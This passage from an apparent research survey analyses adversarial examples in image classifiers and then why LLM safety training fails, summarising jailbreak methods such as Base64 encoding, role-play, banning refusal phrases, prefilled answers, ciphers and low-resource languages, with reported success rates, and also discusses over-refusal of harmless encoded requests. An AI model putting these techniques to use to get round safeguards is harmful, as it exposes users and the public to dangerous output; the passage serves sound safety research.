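Stutz and colleagues made an artificial dataset with a much higher codimension. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. Once the font and letter are chosen, six numbers determine the image, which has 784 pixels.

An adversarial image's distance from the manifold was its difference from the closest match found by searching over the generator's six numbers, with the font and letter held fixed. No such generator exists for the real handwritten digits in the EMNIST dataset, so a flat approximation based on each image's 50 nearest neighbours replaced the manifold there.

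They first found that ordinary adversarial images do leave the manifold. They measured 4,377 adversarial letters, and the closest point on the manifold was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the alteration, so the attack had moved the image almost perpendicular to the manifold. The 3,837 adversarial digits followed the same pattern.

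This supports claim A, but it is less informative than it sounds, because almost any small change to the pixels also points mostly off the manifold. With six manifold directions out of 784, on average less than 1% of a random change's squared length lies along the manifold. Yet random changes rarely fool a classifier. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) compared adversarial changes to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with random changes of the same length. Most of the images kept their correct label under random changes, and accuracy dropped abruptly only when the direction of the change turned far enough towards the adversarial one. So being off the manifold isn't enough to make an adversarial image work. The change also has to be in the right direction, which counts against the simplest version of claim C for images.

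Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial images on the manifold. They changed the generator's settings instead of the pixels and got misclassified letters that were just rotated or sheared slightly differently. For the real datasets, they trained a separate generative model on each class to compress images into short codes and reconstruct them, then altered the codes. This produced meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These images were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial images.

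The third finding was that on-manifold adversarial images behave like ordinary test errors. The researchers trained five classifiers at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the error rate on new images fell, on-manifold attacks also succeeded less often. The relationship was clear for letters and digits but weaker for pictures of clothing, where the generative models were less faithful.

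The fourth finding was that ordinary attacks didn't follow this pattern. Their success rate barely changed as the classifiers saw more data and became more accurate. Adversarial training reduced it, but needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training.

On the spheres, by contrast, the only way to move errors further away is to have fewer of them. The difference plausibly comes from codimension, which is 1 for the spheres and 778 for the letters.

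### What an approximate manifold can support

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues used two approximations of the manifold and concluded that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones.

The first resembles the method of Stutz and colleagues. A generative model turns an image into a code, the attacker alters the code, and the model turns the altered code back into an image. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the strongest ordinary attack they tested, followed by the accuracy after the equivalent generative attack. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

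| How they trained the network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 3.9% / 10.7% | 5.4% / 3.4% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Ordinary attacks | 95.5% / 15.5% | 50.2% / 8.5% | 38.9% / 7.2% |
| Generative attacks | 2.1% / 96.8% | 3.2% / 26.7% | 0.0% / 27.5% |
| Both | 95.7% / 96.0% | 49.8% / 28.5% | 37.9% / 20.5% |

For networks trained on unaltered images, the generative attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. It was far stronger against networks trained to resist ordinary attacks. But that second result is hard to interpret, because ordinary attacks have a limit on how much they can change the pixels and generative attacks don't. A small change to the latent code can produce a large change in the image. The networks may have failed because the changes were on the manifold, or because they were bigger than anything the networks had trained on.

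The second approximation removes this problem by limiting the size of the change. For each class, Xiao and colleagues found the directions in which the training images vary most and restricted the attack to those. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions, an attack along the 500 directions of greatest variation left a network with 12% accuracy. An attack along the 500 directions of least variation left it with 22%, and one that could use every direction left it with 5.27%.

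That comparison is fairer, and it does favour the high-variance directions. But 500 directions are too many to represent the manifold. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class have only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the method. If so, nearly all points in a flat 500-dimensional space are off the manifold, and many of the attacks counted as on-manifold here probably left it. The low-variance attack also cut accuracy sharply, from 92% to 22%.

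The approximations are therefore too rough to establish which kind of attack is stronger. They are better evidence that training against one kind of attack gives little protection against the other, a weaker claim that doesn't depend on exactly where the manifold is. The table shows this in both directions on all three datasets, with large gaps.

### Diffusion models as a better approximation

Later researchers have been able to use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time. Their samples are much more realistic than those of the generative models available in 2018, so it would be natural to assume that everything they produce is on the manifold.

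In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) explain why this is unsafe. Using an ordinary classifier to steer the diffusion model towards a wrong label often produces a normal-looking image with a tiny adversarial alteration, much as an ordinary attack does. Their method instead steers towards images that contain elements of both classes. This imitates a common natural error, in which a classifier relies on context. For example, a network that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may misclassify a shark lying on sand. Their images fooled other networks much more often than those from earlier methods and more closely resembled real test errors. This fits the idea that on-manifold errors come from shortcuts that different networks learn from similar data.

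People can also judge whether a generated image looks real. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 participants rate how modified a set of images looked. None of the six attacks tested, three using diffusion models and three changing colours, produced images that people rated as equivalent to unmodified photographs. This is a reason to be cautious about calling such attacks on-manifold, although an image that looks altered may still be close to the manifold.

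Diffusion models can also test the idea through purification, a defence that tries to push an attacked image back towards the manifold before it is classified. If adversarial changes are mostly off-manifold, purification should remove them. Liu and Wei found that it works, but less well than it first appears and not in the way people had assumed. On CIFAR-10, the purified images were further from the clean originals than the attacked images were, at an average distance of 3.64 compared with 1.08. Much of the protection also came from the random noise that purification adds, because the attacker couldn't predict it. Accuracy under attack was 71.9% with unpredictable noise, but only 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise.

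The remaining 23.7% is much better than the 0.1% Liu and Wei measured with very light purification. They attribute the improvement to compression. With the noise held fixed, purification shrinks the differences between nearby images to about a quarter of their size. Their analysis indicates that it mainly shrinks off-manifold differences and largely preserves on-manifold ones. This is decent evidence that off-manifold changes account for a real part of the vulnerability. The attacks that still succeed aren't necessarily on-manifold, though, since an off-manifold change can still work at a quarter of its size.

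The strongest recent support for the off-manifold account comes from Salvatore and colleagues, who studied how much of image space a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was at least 90% confident, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spread across. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images spread across about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions and still looked like noise. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, a picture of a dog is likely to be very close to some part of it.

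They then compared 18 networks. Those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional class regions, which were further from random images. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, far more than natural images have. But the two measurements aren't fully independent. Random noise varies in every direction, so if the search only has to move it a short way, the finished samples will vary in nearly every direction too. The correlation also doesn't show whether large class regions cause the vulnerability. The experiment does show that networks give confident answers almost everywhere in a space where they have seen almost no data. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that language models are similar, with a vast number of gibberish strings leading to any given next token.

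All these measurements concern pixels. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the internal vectors of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. It finds that more of the variation in adversarial images' vectors lies along directions in which clean images' vectors vary little.

### Different remedies

Off-manifold failures and on-manifold errors need different treatment. More ordinary training data will not fix an off-manifold failure, because ordinary data all lie outside the region where it occurs. Developers have to constrain the classifier directly, for instance by adversarial training, or block or alter the input before it reaches the classifier. An on-manifold error occurs because the classifier has not fully learned its task, so more examples, or better chosen ones, should help.

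Stutz and colleagues found that training on on-manifold adversarial images made classifiers more accurate on new images, especially when training data were scarce. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) also reports that classifiers that recognise AI-generated pictures generalised better after training on adversarial images from a diffusion model than after training on pixel-level attacks. However, in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, training on generative attacks raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 78.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 78.9%. Stutz and colleagues had already seen the gains shrink as the manifold became harder to approximate.

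Whether an adversarial input lies off the manifold also affects how well a detector can work. An off-manifold input is at least unusual, so a detector may be able to flag it. On the spheres, an adversarial point is an ordinary data point that the classifier gets wrong, and, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, nothing about it would show that someone had tampered with it.

If jailbreaks divide in the same way, a filter for strange text might catch gibberish suffixes but miss harmful requests reworded into the past tense. Including requests like these in safety training would be a more promising defense against them.

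## Which inputs safety training covers and which it misses

A set of safety-training examples can fit more than one rule about when to refuse. Suppose every request in the set is in ordinary English. The rule "refuse harmful requests" gets all the examples right, but so does "refuse harmful requests only when they are in ordinary English". The two rules differ only on requests in other languages or in code, and the set contains none of those, so a model's accuracy on the examples doesn't show which rule it learned.

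### What decides between rules that fit the same examples

In a toy model, each request gets a refusal score. A harmless request scores *c*, a harmful one scores *c* + *a*, and a harmful one in plain English scores *c* + *a* + *b*. The logistic formula turns the score into a probability of refusing, which is 2% at −4, 50% at 0 and 98% at +4. If training on plain English requests ends with harmless ones at −4 and harmful ones at +4, then *a* + *b* must be 8, but any split of the 8 between *a* and *b* fits the training examples.

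Gradient descent determines the values of *a* and *b* instead. Every harmful training example is in English, so each update changes *a* and *b* by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. If they start equal, both end at 4. A harmful request in another language then scores 0, and the model refuses it half the time. If earlier training left *a* three points above *b*, the request scores 1.5 and the model refuses it 82% of the time, compared with 18% if *a* started three points below *b*.

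This is claim B in its second sense, because something other than the safety examples determines the response. But safety training still affects requests that weren't in its examples, because *a* applies to every language. With equal starting values, the model refuses half of the harmful requests in other languages and 2% of the harmless ones.

### The 2023 tests of two failure modes

Mismatched generalisation is the same problem in a real model. Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on it, and others based on competing objectives, on three models released in early 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests, drawn or adapted from the two companies' safety tests, and put each one into 30 prompt formats, including the unaltered request as a control. They labelled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, but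 didn't grade the answers for accuracy.

The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

| What the prompt did | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 3% | 0% |
| Put the request in Base64 and asked for a Base64 answer | 34% | 38% |
| Put only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Specified an opening for the answer | 22% | 0% |
| Specified a plain greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
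| Ruled out common refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Reversed those rules | 0% | 0% |
| Used the most successful role-play | 75% | 0% |
| Used the model's worst combination of simple attacks | 94% | 84% |

Each of the 32 requests accounts for about three percentage points, so the gap between 3% and 6% is a single request. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude. On another 317 requests that the researchers hadn't seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

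The Base64 results support mismatched generalisation, but the unusual prompt seems to be only part of the explanation. GPT-4 refused 66% of requests even when both the request and the answer were in Base64, so its safety training often extended to the encoding. Encoding only the request worked far less often than encoding both, whereas the two should have worked about equally well if only the prompt mattered. Wei and colleagues think the model's partly written answer also influences whether it refuses, which would make the unusual answer part of the cause.

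### The model has to understand the request

Mismatched generalisation occurs only when an input is rare in safety training but the model can still read it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on-topic answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear. It apparently couldn't follow the encoding, so the low rate doesn't mean it was better protected than GPT-4. ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, was similarly ineffective on the larger models, and 91% of Claude's responses to it were unclear.

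This limits claim B. The inputs furthest from all training data are random strings, and a model can't help with a harmful request it can't recognize. The risky inputs are far enough from the safety examples to escape refusal but close enough to the pretraining data for the model to understand. This range can widen as models become more capable. Wei and colleagues predicted this in 2023 and concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

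A model may be able to use an encoding that did not appear in its pretraining data. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn a cipher within a conversation, and that their safety training is much less effective when they use it.

Unfamiliar formats can also make a model less willing to answer. A third rule fits the English-only training set: "refuse harmful requests, and anything that looks strange". Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found one model that behaves this way. They tested four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. They sent each request in plain text and again with its letters swapped for lookalike characters, inside a template that announced the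 encoding.

| Model | Refused plain text: harmful / harmless | Refused lookalike text: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 91% / 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 93% / 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 91% / 63% |

A test that used only harmful requests would rate all four models as safe on lookalike text. The harmless requests show that Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, while Qwen mostly still did. The four models agree closely on plain harmless requests but hardly at all on encoded ones, which is some support for claim B. This comparison isn't a clean test of the claim, because the models also had different training data.

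A test that kept the template but left the request in plain text showed that the template caused most of the loss on two of the four models. The characters caused most of it on a third model. A format can therefore be unusual because of its instructions, even if every word is familiar.

Another encoding had the opposite effect on Tülu. When requests used Unicode's mathematical bold letters, which Tülu could read perfectly, it refused only 44% of the harmful ones and 6% of the harmless ones, as mismatched generalisation predicts. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters and refused every request. None of the four models could read Base64, so the best-known example of mismatched generalisation doesn't apply to them.

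These are small models, and the best-defended systems of 2026 are much harder to break. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. However, the cost of breaking the four models varied more than a hundredfold. The ranking reflects each system's safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how well safety training alone extends to encoded text.

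### Rare languages

Languages with little text online are a more natural test than ciphers, because people use them for ordinary questions. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into such languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that translation raised the prompts' success rate against a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

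More recent tests show that the problem has persisted in some models and that its severity varies by language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Refusal may extend to Belarusian much better than to Tajik because Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which has far more text online, but the comparison doesn't test that.

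Other models show much smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe responses (9.3%) to 375 prompts in five other languages. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0013), but poor translations, errors by the automated judge and unfamiliar cultural references could each explain part of it. In *LSR* (2026), a model that was about 90% safe in English complied with 45–65% of harmful requests in West African languages. *LSR* tested only one model on a small set of prompts.

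A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading, because the model may not have understood the question. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests in English, translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and tested six models. Native speakers judged separately whether each response was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

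Most of the models understood Yoruba poorly, which reduced the number of harmful answers they gave. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, showed understanding in only 28% of its Yoruba responses. Some models refused none of the Yoruba requests, but many of their replies were confused. To give a harmful answer, a model must be able to help with the request as well as fail to refuse it. GPT-4o Mini had the largest gap between languages, with an attack success rate 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English.

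Models can also understand a harmful request without refusing it. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) reports that five smaller commercial models failed to contain derogatory speech in Bangla even when they understood it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of internal activations, also suggests that models can represent a request's meaning without triggering refusal.

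These results support part of claim B. Safety training in well-covered languages often does not determine how a model responds in rare ones. But the 92% compliance rate for harmful requests in Tajik reflects a strong default, presumably left by earlier training, rather than chance.

### When training pulls in two directions

Competing objectives don't fit claim B, because they involve conflicting training rather than missing training. Safety training covers harmful requests in plain English. If the prompt also tells the model to avoid its usual refusal phrases, it draws on the model's training to follow instructions, which is also extensive. Reversing those rules cut GPT-4's on-topic answers from 25% to zero, so, as with the plain greeting, the content of the instructions mattered, not just their strangeness.

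The conflict is partly built into a common method of safety training. Developers reward the model for good responses but also penalise it for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, so that it stays fluent and useful. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the best possible compromise is

new odds of refusing = old odds × exp(reward advantage of refusing / *β*)

Suppose the earlier version refuses a certain harmful request 10% of the time, and the reward advantage of refusing divided by *β* is 5. The odds of refusal rise by a factor of about 148, from 1:9 to about 16:1, so the new model refuses 94% of the time. Now suppose a different prompt makes refusal a very odd continuation, and the earlier version refuses only one time in 10,000. With the same reward advantage, the new model refuses 1.5% of the time.

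Training favours refusal equally strongly in both cases, and it fully determines the model's behaviour in the second. The model answers there because answering best balances the reward against the penalty. More examples of the same kind wouldn't change the result, but a larger reward for refusing or a weaker penalty would. Wei and colleagues make this argument informally, noting that the training objective for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, included such a penalty.

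In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) changed the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version during training. For harmful requests only, they gave the earlier version a reminder to follow ethical standards, so the penalty kept the model close to a version less likely to give a harmful answer. The average attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 42.0% to 37.0%, and the model's score on a helpfulness test fell from 6.8 to 6.6. Models trained with the old and new penalties used the same dataset, so wider coverage of prompts can't explain the improvement. However, most attacks that worked before still worked.

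A defender of claim B can reply that safety training may contain many harmful requests and many formatting instructions but few prompts that combine the two, so it would not determine how the model resolves the conflict. Results from Claude v1.3 give this reply some support. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed on it, although one succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4. Direct training apparently settled that conflict, but it also made Claude refuse a harmless request in the same role-plays.

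So the two failure modes overlap in practice, but we can distinguish them by asking whether the failure would remain if the combination were common in training. In the worked example it would, so a sparsely populated region of the training data doesn't explain the failure.

### Gaps in the answer rather than the prompt

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on both the prompt and the answer so far. Most refusals in safety training begin at the first word, so the model is rarely trained to stop once it has started a harmful answer. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment, because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

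For example, suppose a model almost always refuses at the first token, but has only a one in 10,000 chance of switching to a refusal at each later token. If something gets it past the first token, it will finish a 500-token answer about 95% of the time.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when FAR.AI asked directly and with up to 99.4% when FAR.AI supplied the opening of the model's answer. Unusual requests can't explain the difference, because the model refused nearly all the harmful requests that FAR.AI made directly.

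Here, safety training misses some positions within an answer rather than some kinds of request. The failure also involves competing objectives, since pretraining strongly favours continuing a text the way it began.

### Does refusal stop at the edge of the safety data?

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* that safety training creates only local "safety regions", and that harmful knowledge from pretraining remains accessible outside them. Their theory closely matches the geometric explanation of jailbreaks.

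Their argument has two main steps. The first is that safety training covers only part of the range of inputs that pretraining covers. They attribute this to its smaller volume, its restricted formats and the filtering of its content. The second step concerns the probability that the trained model gives a particular response. Inside the covered region, this is proportional to

pretrained probability × exp(*A* − *γD*)

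where *A* represents the effect of safety training, *D* measures drift from the pretrained model and *γ* is the weight on that drift. Outside the region, *A* disappears from the formula, and the model largely reverts to its pretrained behavior.

The first step is plausible, but the second is too strong. If the effect of safety training vanished outside the covered region, refusal wouldn't extend to unfamiliar inputs at all. The toy model shows why it can, since the same weights handle both familiar and unfamiliar requests. GPT-4's refusal of most Base64 requests suggests that it does so in practice. (As printed, the formula for the outside region also lacks the factor that would make the probabilities add up to one.)

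The theory also depends on how one defines the region that safety training covers. If the region contains only the training prompts, nearly every new request lies outside it, and models should answer most new harmful requests, but they don't. If it contains every input to which refusal generalises, the theory amounts to the claim that refusal fails where it doesn't generalise.

Lian and colleagues also tested an attack that moves requests outside the format used in safety training. It succeeded on all 300 harmful requests for 19 of 23 open models. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, complied with 1.7% of the plain requests and 100% under the attack. This shows that those models' safety training was fragile, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the covered region, because the attack also searched for versions of each request that worked.

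### A bound that ignores distance from the data

Su and colleagues give a statistical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable, and it doesn't depend on how unusual a prompt is. They divide each prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the wording around it). The concept determines the set of possible answers, some harmful and some safe, and the query changes only how probable each answer is. A jailbreak is a query that raises the total probability of harmful answers to some threshold *p*.

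Two assumptions do most of the work. One is that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never removes them from the set. The other is that an attacker can find queries that shift the answer probabilities towards harm by up to a distance *ε*. The chance that a jailbreak exists is then at least

1 − *γ*ₛ(1 − Φ(*a* + *ε*√(*n* − 1)))

where *n* is the number of possible answers and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The quantity *a* increases with the number of harmful answers. The term 1 − Φ(…) limits what share of all possible probability assignments is safe even after the attacker's shift. *γ*ₛ is the highest density of trained models within that safe zone, relative to an even spread.

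Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, 101 of them harmful, with *p* = 10% and *ε* = 0.05. If we treat the approximation for *a* as exact, *a* is zero and the safe zone covers at most about 6% of the possibilities. If trained models were spread evenly, an attacker would succeed at least 94% of the time. But safety training is meant to move models into the safe zone. If it makes them 20 times denser somewhere in that zone, the lower bound on the attacker's success rate falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

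The same happens for any training method that puts every model in the safe zone, because the peak density times the zone's size is then at least one. Calling jailbreaks "unavoidable" is therefore too strong. The theorem shows that they are likely unless safety training concentrates models heavily in a small region, but it does not establish whether training can do that.

The bound doesn't include distance from the training data, which matters for claim B. *ε* measures how far a query moves the model's output, whether the query is gibberish or an everyday sentence, so the argument doesn't show whether the weakness lies far from the data or close to it. It does require the model to give sensible answers to prompts it has never seen, and mismatched generalisation is limited by the same need for understanding.

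### Weak directions beside ordinary harmful requests

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) looks for weaknesses very close to requests that a model refuses. It treats a prompt as a list of embedding vectors that can change continuously. A refusal-escape direction is a small change to those vectors that makes the model more likely to answer without changing its estimate of how harmful the request is.

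For example, suppose the model's tendency to answer rises by 3 per unit along one input direction and by 4 per unit along a perpendicular direction. Suppose also that only the first direction affects whether the model classifies the request as harmful. The second is then an escape direction, because a step of 0.1 along it raises the tendency to answer by 0.4 without changing the perceived meaning. Chen and colleagues compute escape directions by taking the gradient of the tendency to answer and subtracting its component along meaning-sensitive directions.

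A model provably can't remove escape directions completely from a region of harmful inputs if the changes needed there conflict with how it should behave on harmless ones. The proof assumes that the relevant functions are analytic, which means that their values on any small open region determine them everywhere in the connected region around it. A network therefore can't follow one such function on harmful inputs and a different one on harmless inputs. This rules out only complete removal, so training might still make the escape directions too weak to matter.

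The experiments used five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and five published attacks. For each model and attack, the researchers collected 100 pairs of a refused request and a jailbreak version that worked. They padded the prompts with blank vectors to the same length, then moved in a straight line from the refused request to the jailbreak. Adding the blanks exposed escape directions, which also accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering along the path.

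Both results follow partly from the definitions. Chen and colleagues identify the meaning-sensitive directions from the request before padding, so any change confined to the blank positions automatically counts as preserving the meaning. If an attack only adds text around an unchanged request, the whole shift must lie along escape directions.

In a substantial share of cases, the model gave harmful answers in the first half of the path, and in many cases it did so within the first 5%. This suggests that the model has a weakness close to requests that safety training covers well, rather than in a remote region.

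However, nobody could type those intermediate points, because a vector 5% of the way from a blank to a real token generally matches no token. The experiment is good evidence that the refusal boundary runs close to ordinary harmful requests in embedding space, but it doesn't show how many of the nearby weak points an attacker can reach with words.

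## Whether wider safety training closes the gaps

Changing the training data tests claims B and C more directly than comparing prompts does. If a model answers disguised harmful requests because safety training included no examples of that disguise, adding examples should restore refusal, and the benefit should fade for requests unlike those examples. But the added training could also restore refusal by making the model refuse more of everything, or by making it respond more strongly to signs of harm wherever they appear.

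In the toy model of refusal scores, a harmful request in an unfamiliar language scores 0 and a harmless one scores −4. Training can raise the harmful request's score to +4 in several ways. We can distinguish these by the different refusal rates they lead to elsewhere.

| What training changes | Harmful, trained language | Harmless, trained language | Harmful, another unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|---|
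| Adds 4 for harmful requests in that language only | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| Adds 4 to every request | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Adds 4 to the weight on harm | 98% | 2% | 98% |

A test that uses only harmful requests in the trained language gives 98% every time. To learn what training did, researchers also need to test harmless requests and formats that the new data don't include.

### The same requests with reasoned refusals

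Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, changed the answers in the training data but kept the requests the same. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model with no safety training. As a baseline, they trained it in the usual way to give short refusals to plainly worded harmful requests and to answer ordinary ones. The smaller of two training sets had 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests, and the larger had 5,000 and 30,000.

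They then tested the model on plain requests and on disguises that weren't in the training data: role-play prompts that users had shared online, a prompt with a secret-code theme (Self Cipher), requests reworded into the past tense, and persuasive appeals. The table gives attack success rates. The third column counts an attack as successful only if all 64 sampled answers were harmful.

| Attack | Short refusals, small set | Short refusals, large set | Same model, 64 samples | Reasoned refusals, large set |
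|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role-play | 31.5% | 45.5% | 5% | 4% |
| Self Cipher | 50% | 58% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 66% | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| Persuasion | 84% | 92% | 32% | 44% |

The larger set of short refusals helped against plain and past-tense requests, but the other three attacks became more successful. Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is so easy to learn that the model picks up superficial cues from the training requests. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* similarly argues that models learn poor decision boundaries because they have to infer the safety rules from labelled examples.

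Safety Reasoning with Guidelines replaces each short refusal in the training data with step-by-step reasoning that ends in a refusal. GPT-4o writes this reasoning under guidelines that require it to consider the request in several steps, reflect on its progress, score its own safety and base its answer on that score. An automated check discards examples that don't follow the guidelines or don't end in a refusal. The model then trains on the remaining examples without seeing the guidelines.

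Attack success rates fell sharply on all four disguises, although the new data contained no disguised requests. The gain therefore can't come from filling those gaps in the space of prompts. This counts against the simplest version of claim C, at least for role-play and Self Cipher, where the attacks almost stopped working. Persuasion still worked 44% of the time. The main results don't test for needless refusals. Average performance on coding, maths and tool use held up, but a model can do well on those and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

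### Why repeated sampling suggests unused knowledge

The 64-sample column is the main evidence that the model had already learned what it needed. In ordinary testing, the model picks the most probable token at each step, which gives one fixed answer. Sampling can also produce its less probable answers. If a disguise completely hid the harm in a request from the model, the model should refuse it about as rarely as it refuses harmless requests. A safe answer among the samples suggests that the model can sometimes connect the disguised prompt with refusal, even though its usual answer is harmful.

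This is a lenient test. A model that gives a harmful answer 95% of the time has a 96% chance of producing at least one safe answer in 64 tries. The automated judge checks for harmful content, so some of the answers it counts as safe may be confused or off-topic. A useful control would be to put harmless requests in the same disguises and sample those 64 times too. If the model refused them just as often, its occasional refusals of harmful requests would be weak evidence that it recognises harm.

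The uncertainty also isn't spread evenly over prompts. With eight samples per prompt, persuasion succeeded 64% of the time. If every prompt had the same chance of a safe answer, the success rate with 64 samples would be 0.64 to the power 8, or about 3%, but it was 32%. So for about a third of the persuasive prompts, the model gave a harmful answer in all 64 samples. The model has a firm tendency to answer those prompts, so refusal isn't undetermined in the sense of varying from one sample to the next.

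A smaller experiment shows that a model's reasoning can contain safety knowledge that doesn't affect its answer. With reasoning alone on the small training set, Self Cipher attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 50% for short refusals, but role-play attacks still succeeded 30% of the time. In one example, a model trained to reflect and score itself gave its reasoning the lowest safety score and then answered the harmful request. Requiring the answer to agree with the score reduced role-play's success rate to 4.5%.

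Reminding a model of a guideline can also help. PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a request, succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B model trained on reasoning. Adding a guideline about invented roles and scenarios before each request cut that to 14%. The same guideline made no difference for the model trained on short refusals, where PAIR succeeded 96% of the time with or without it.

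### Training on trick questions

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, tried training on 72,000 questions that are mostly unrelated to safety. The questions were derived from posts on Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for trick questions. A typical puzzle asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. During training, a frozen copy of the model is given a note explaining the trap, and the model learns to bring its answers closer to the copy's.

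They tested three open reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three collections of jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones. They counted an attack as successful if the judge labelled the answer unsafe or controversial. Trick questions alone reduced the success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection, by 9.2 percentage points on average.

They also compared models that received identical safety training on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. Jailbreaks succeeded 12 percentage points less often, on average, against the models that had first trained on trick questions. For Qwen3-8B, the success rate on the WildJailbreak collection was 41% with that earlier training and 65% without it.

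A general increase in refusals can't easily explain this. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, all three models refused less often after training on trick questions alone. After safety training, the models that had started with trick questions did refuse slightly more, by 0.8 to 2 points. The evidence is limited because each configuration was trained only once. About 1% of the trick questions also concerned safety, and the researchers didn't test the effect of leaving those out.

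They also offer a theory of when such training should transfer. It treats a disguise as a change to the surface of a request that leaves the meaning alone. In a simplified linear model, the average change in the request's internal representation is at most

*ρ*(*E* cos *α* + *L* sin *α*)

where *ρ* is the size of the surface change and *α* is the angle between it and the changes that training covered. *E* shrinks as the model gets better at the training questions, while *L* is its sensitivity to changes that training didn't cover. If *α* is zero, better training directly limits the disguise's effect. At 90 degrees, it guarantees nothing.

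Under this explanation, training has to cover the ways a prompt can mislead the model, rather than the range of harmful requests. A car-wash puzzle and a role-play jailbreak could mislead it in similar ways even though their text is very different. The experiments don't test this explanation because the researchers didn't measure *α*.

In their written reasoning, models that had first seen trick questions identified what a disguised request was asking for about as well as models that had the same safety training without those questions. But a safety rule determined their response before any harmful planning 14 to 16 points more often. As in Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, the models mostly improved at using a judgement they could already make.

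### Training on perturbed activations

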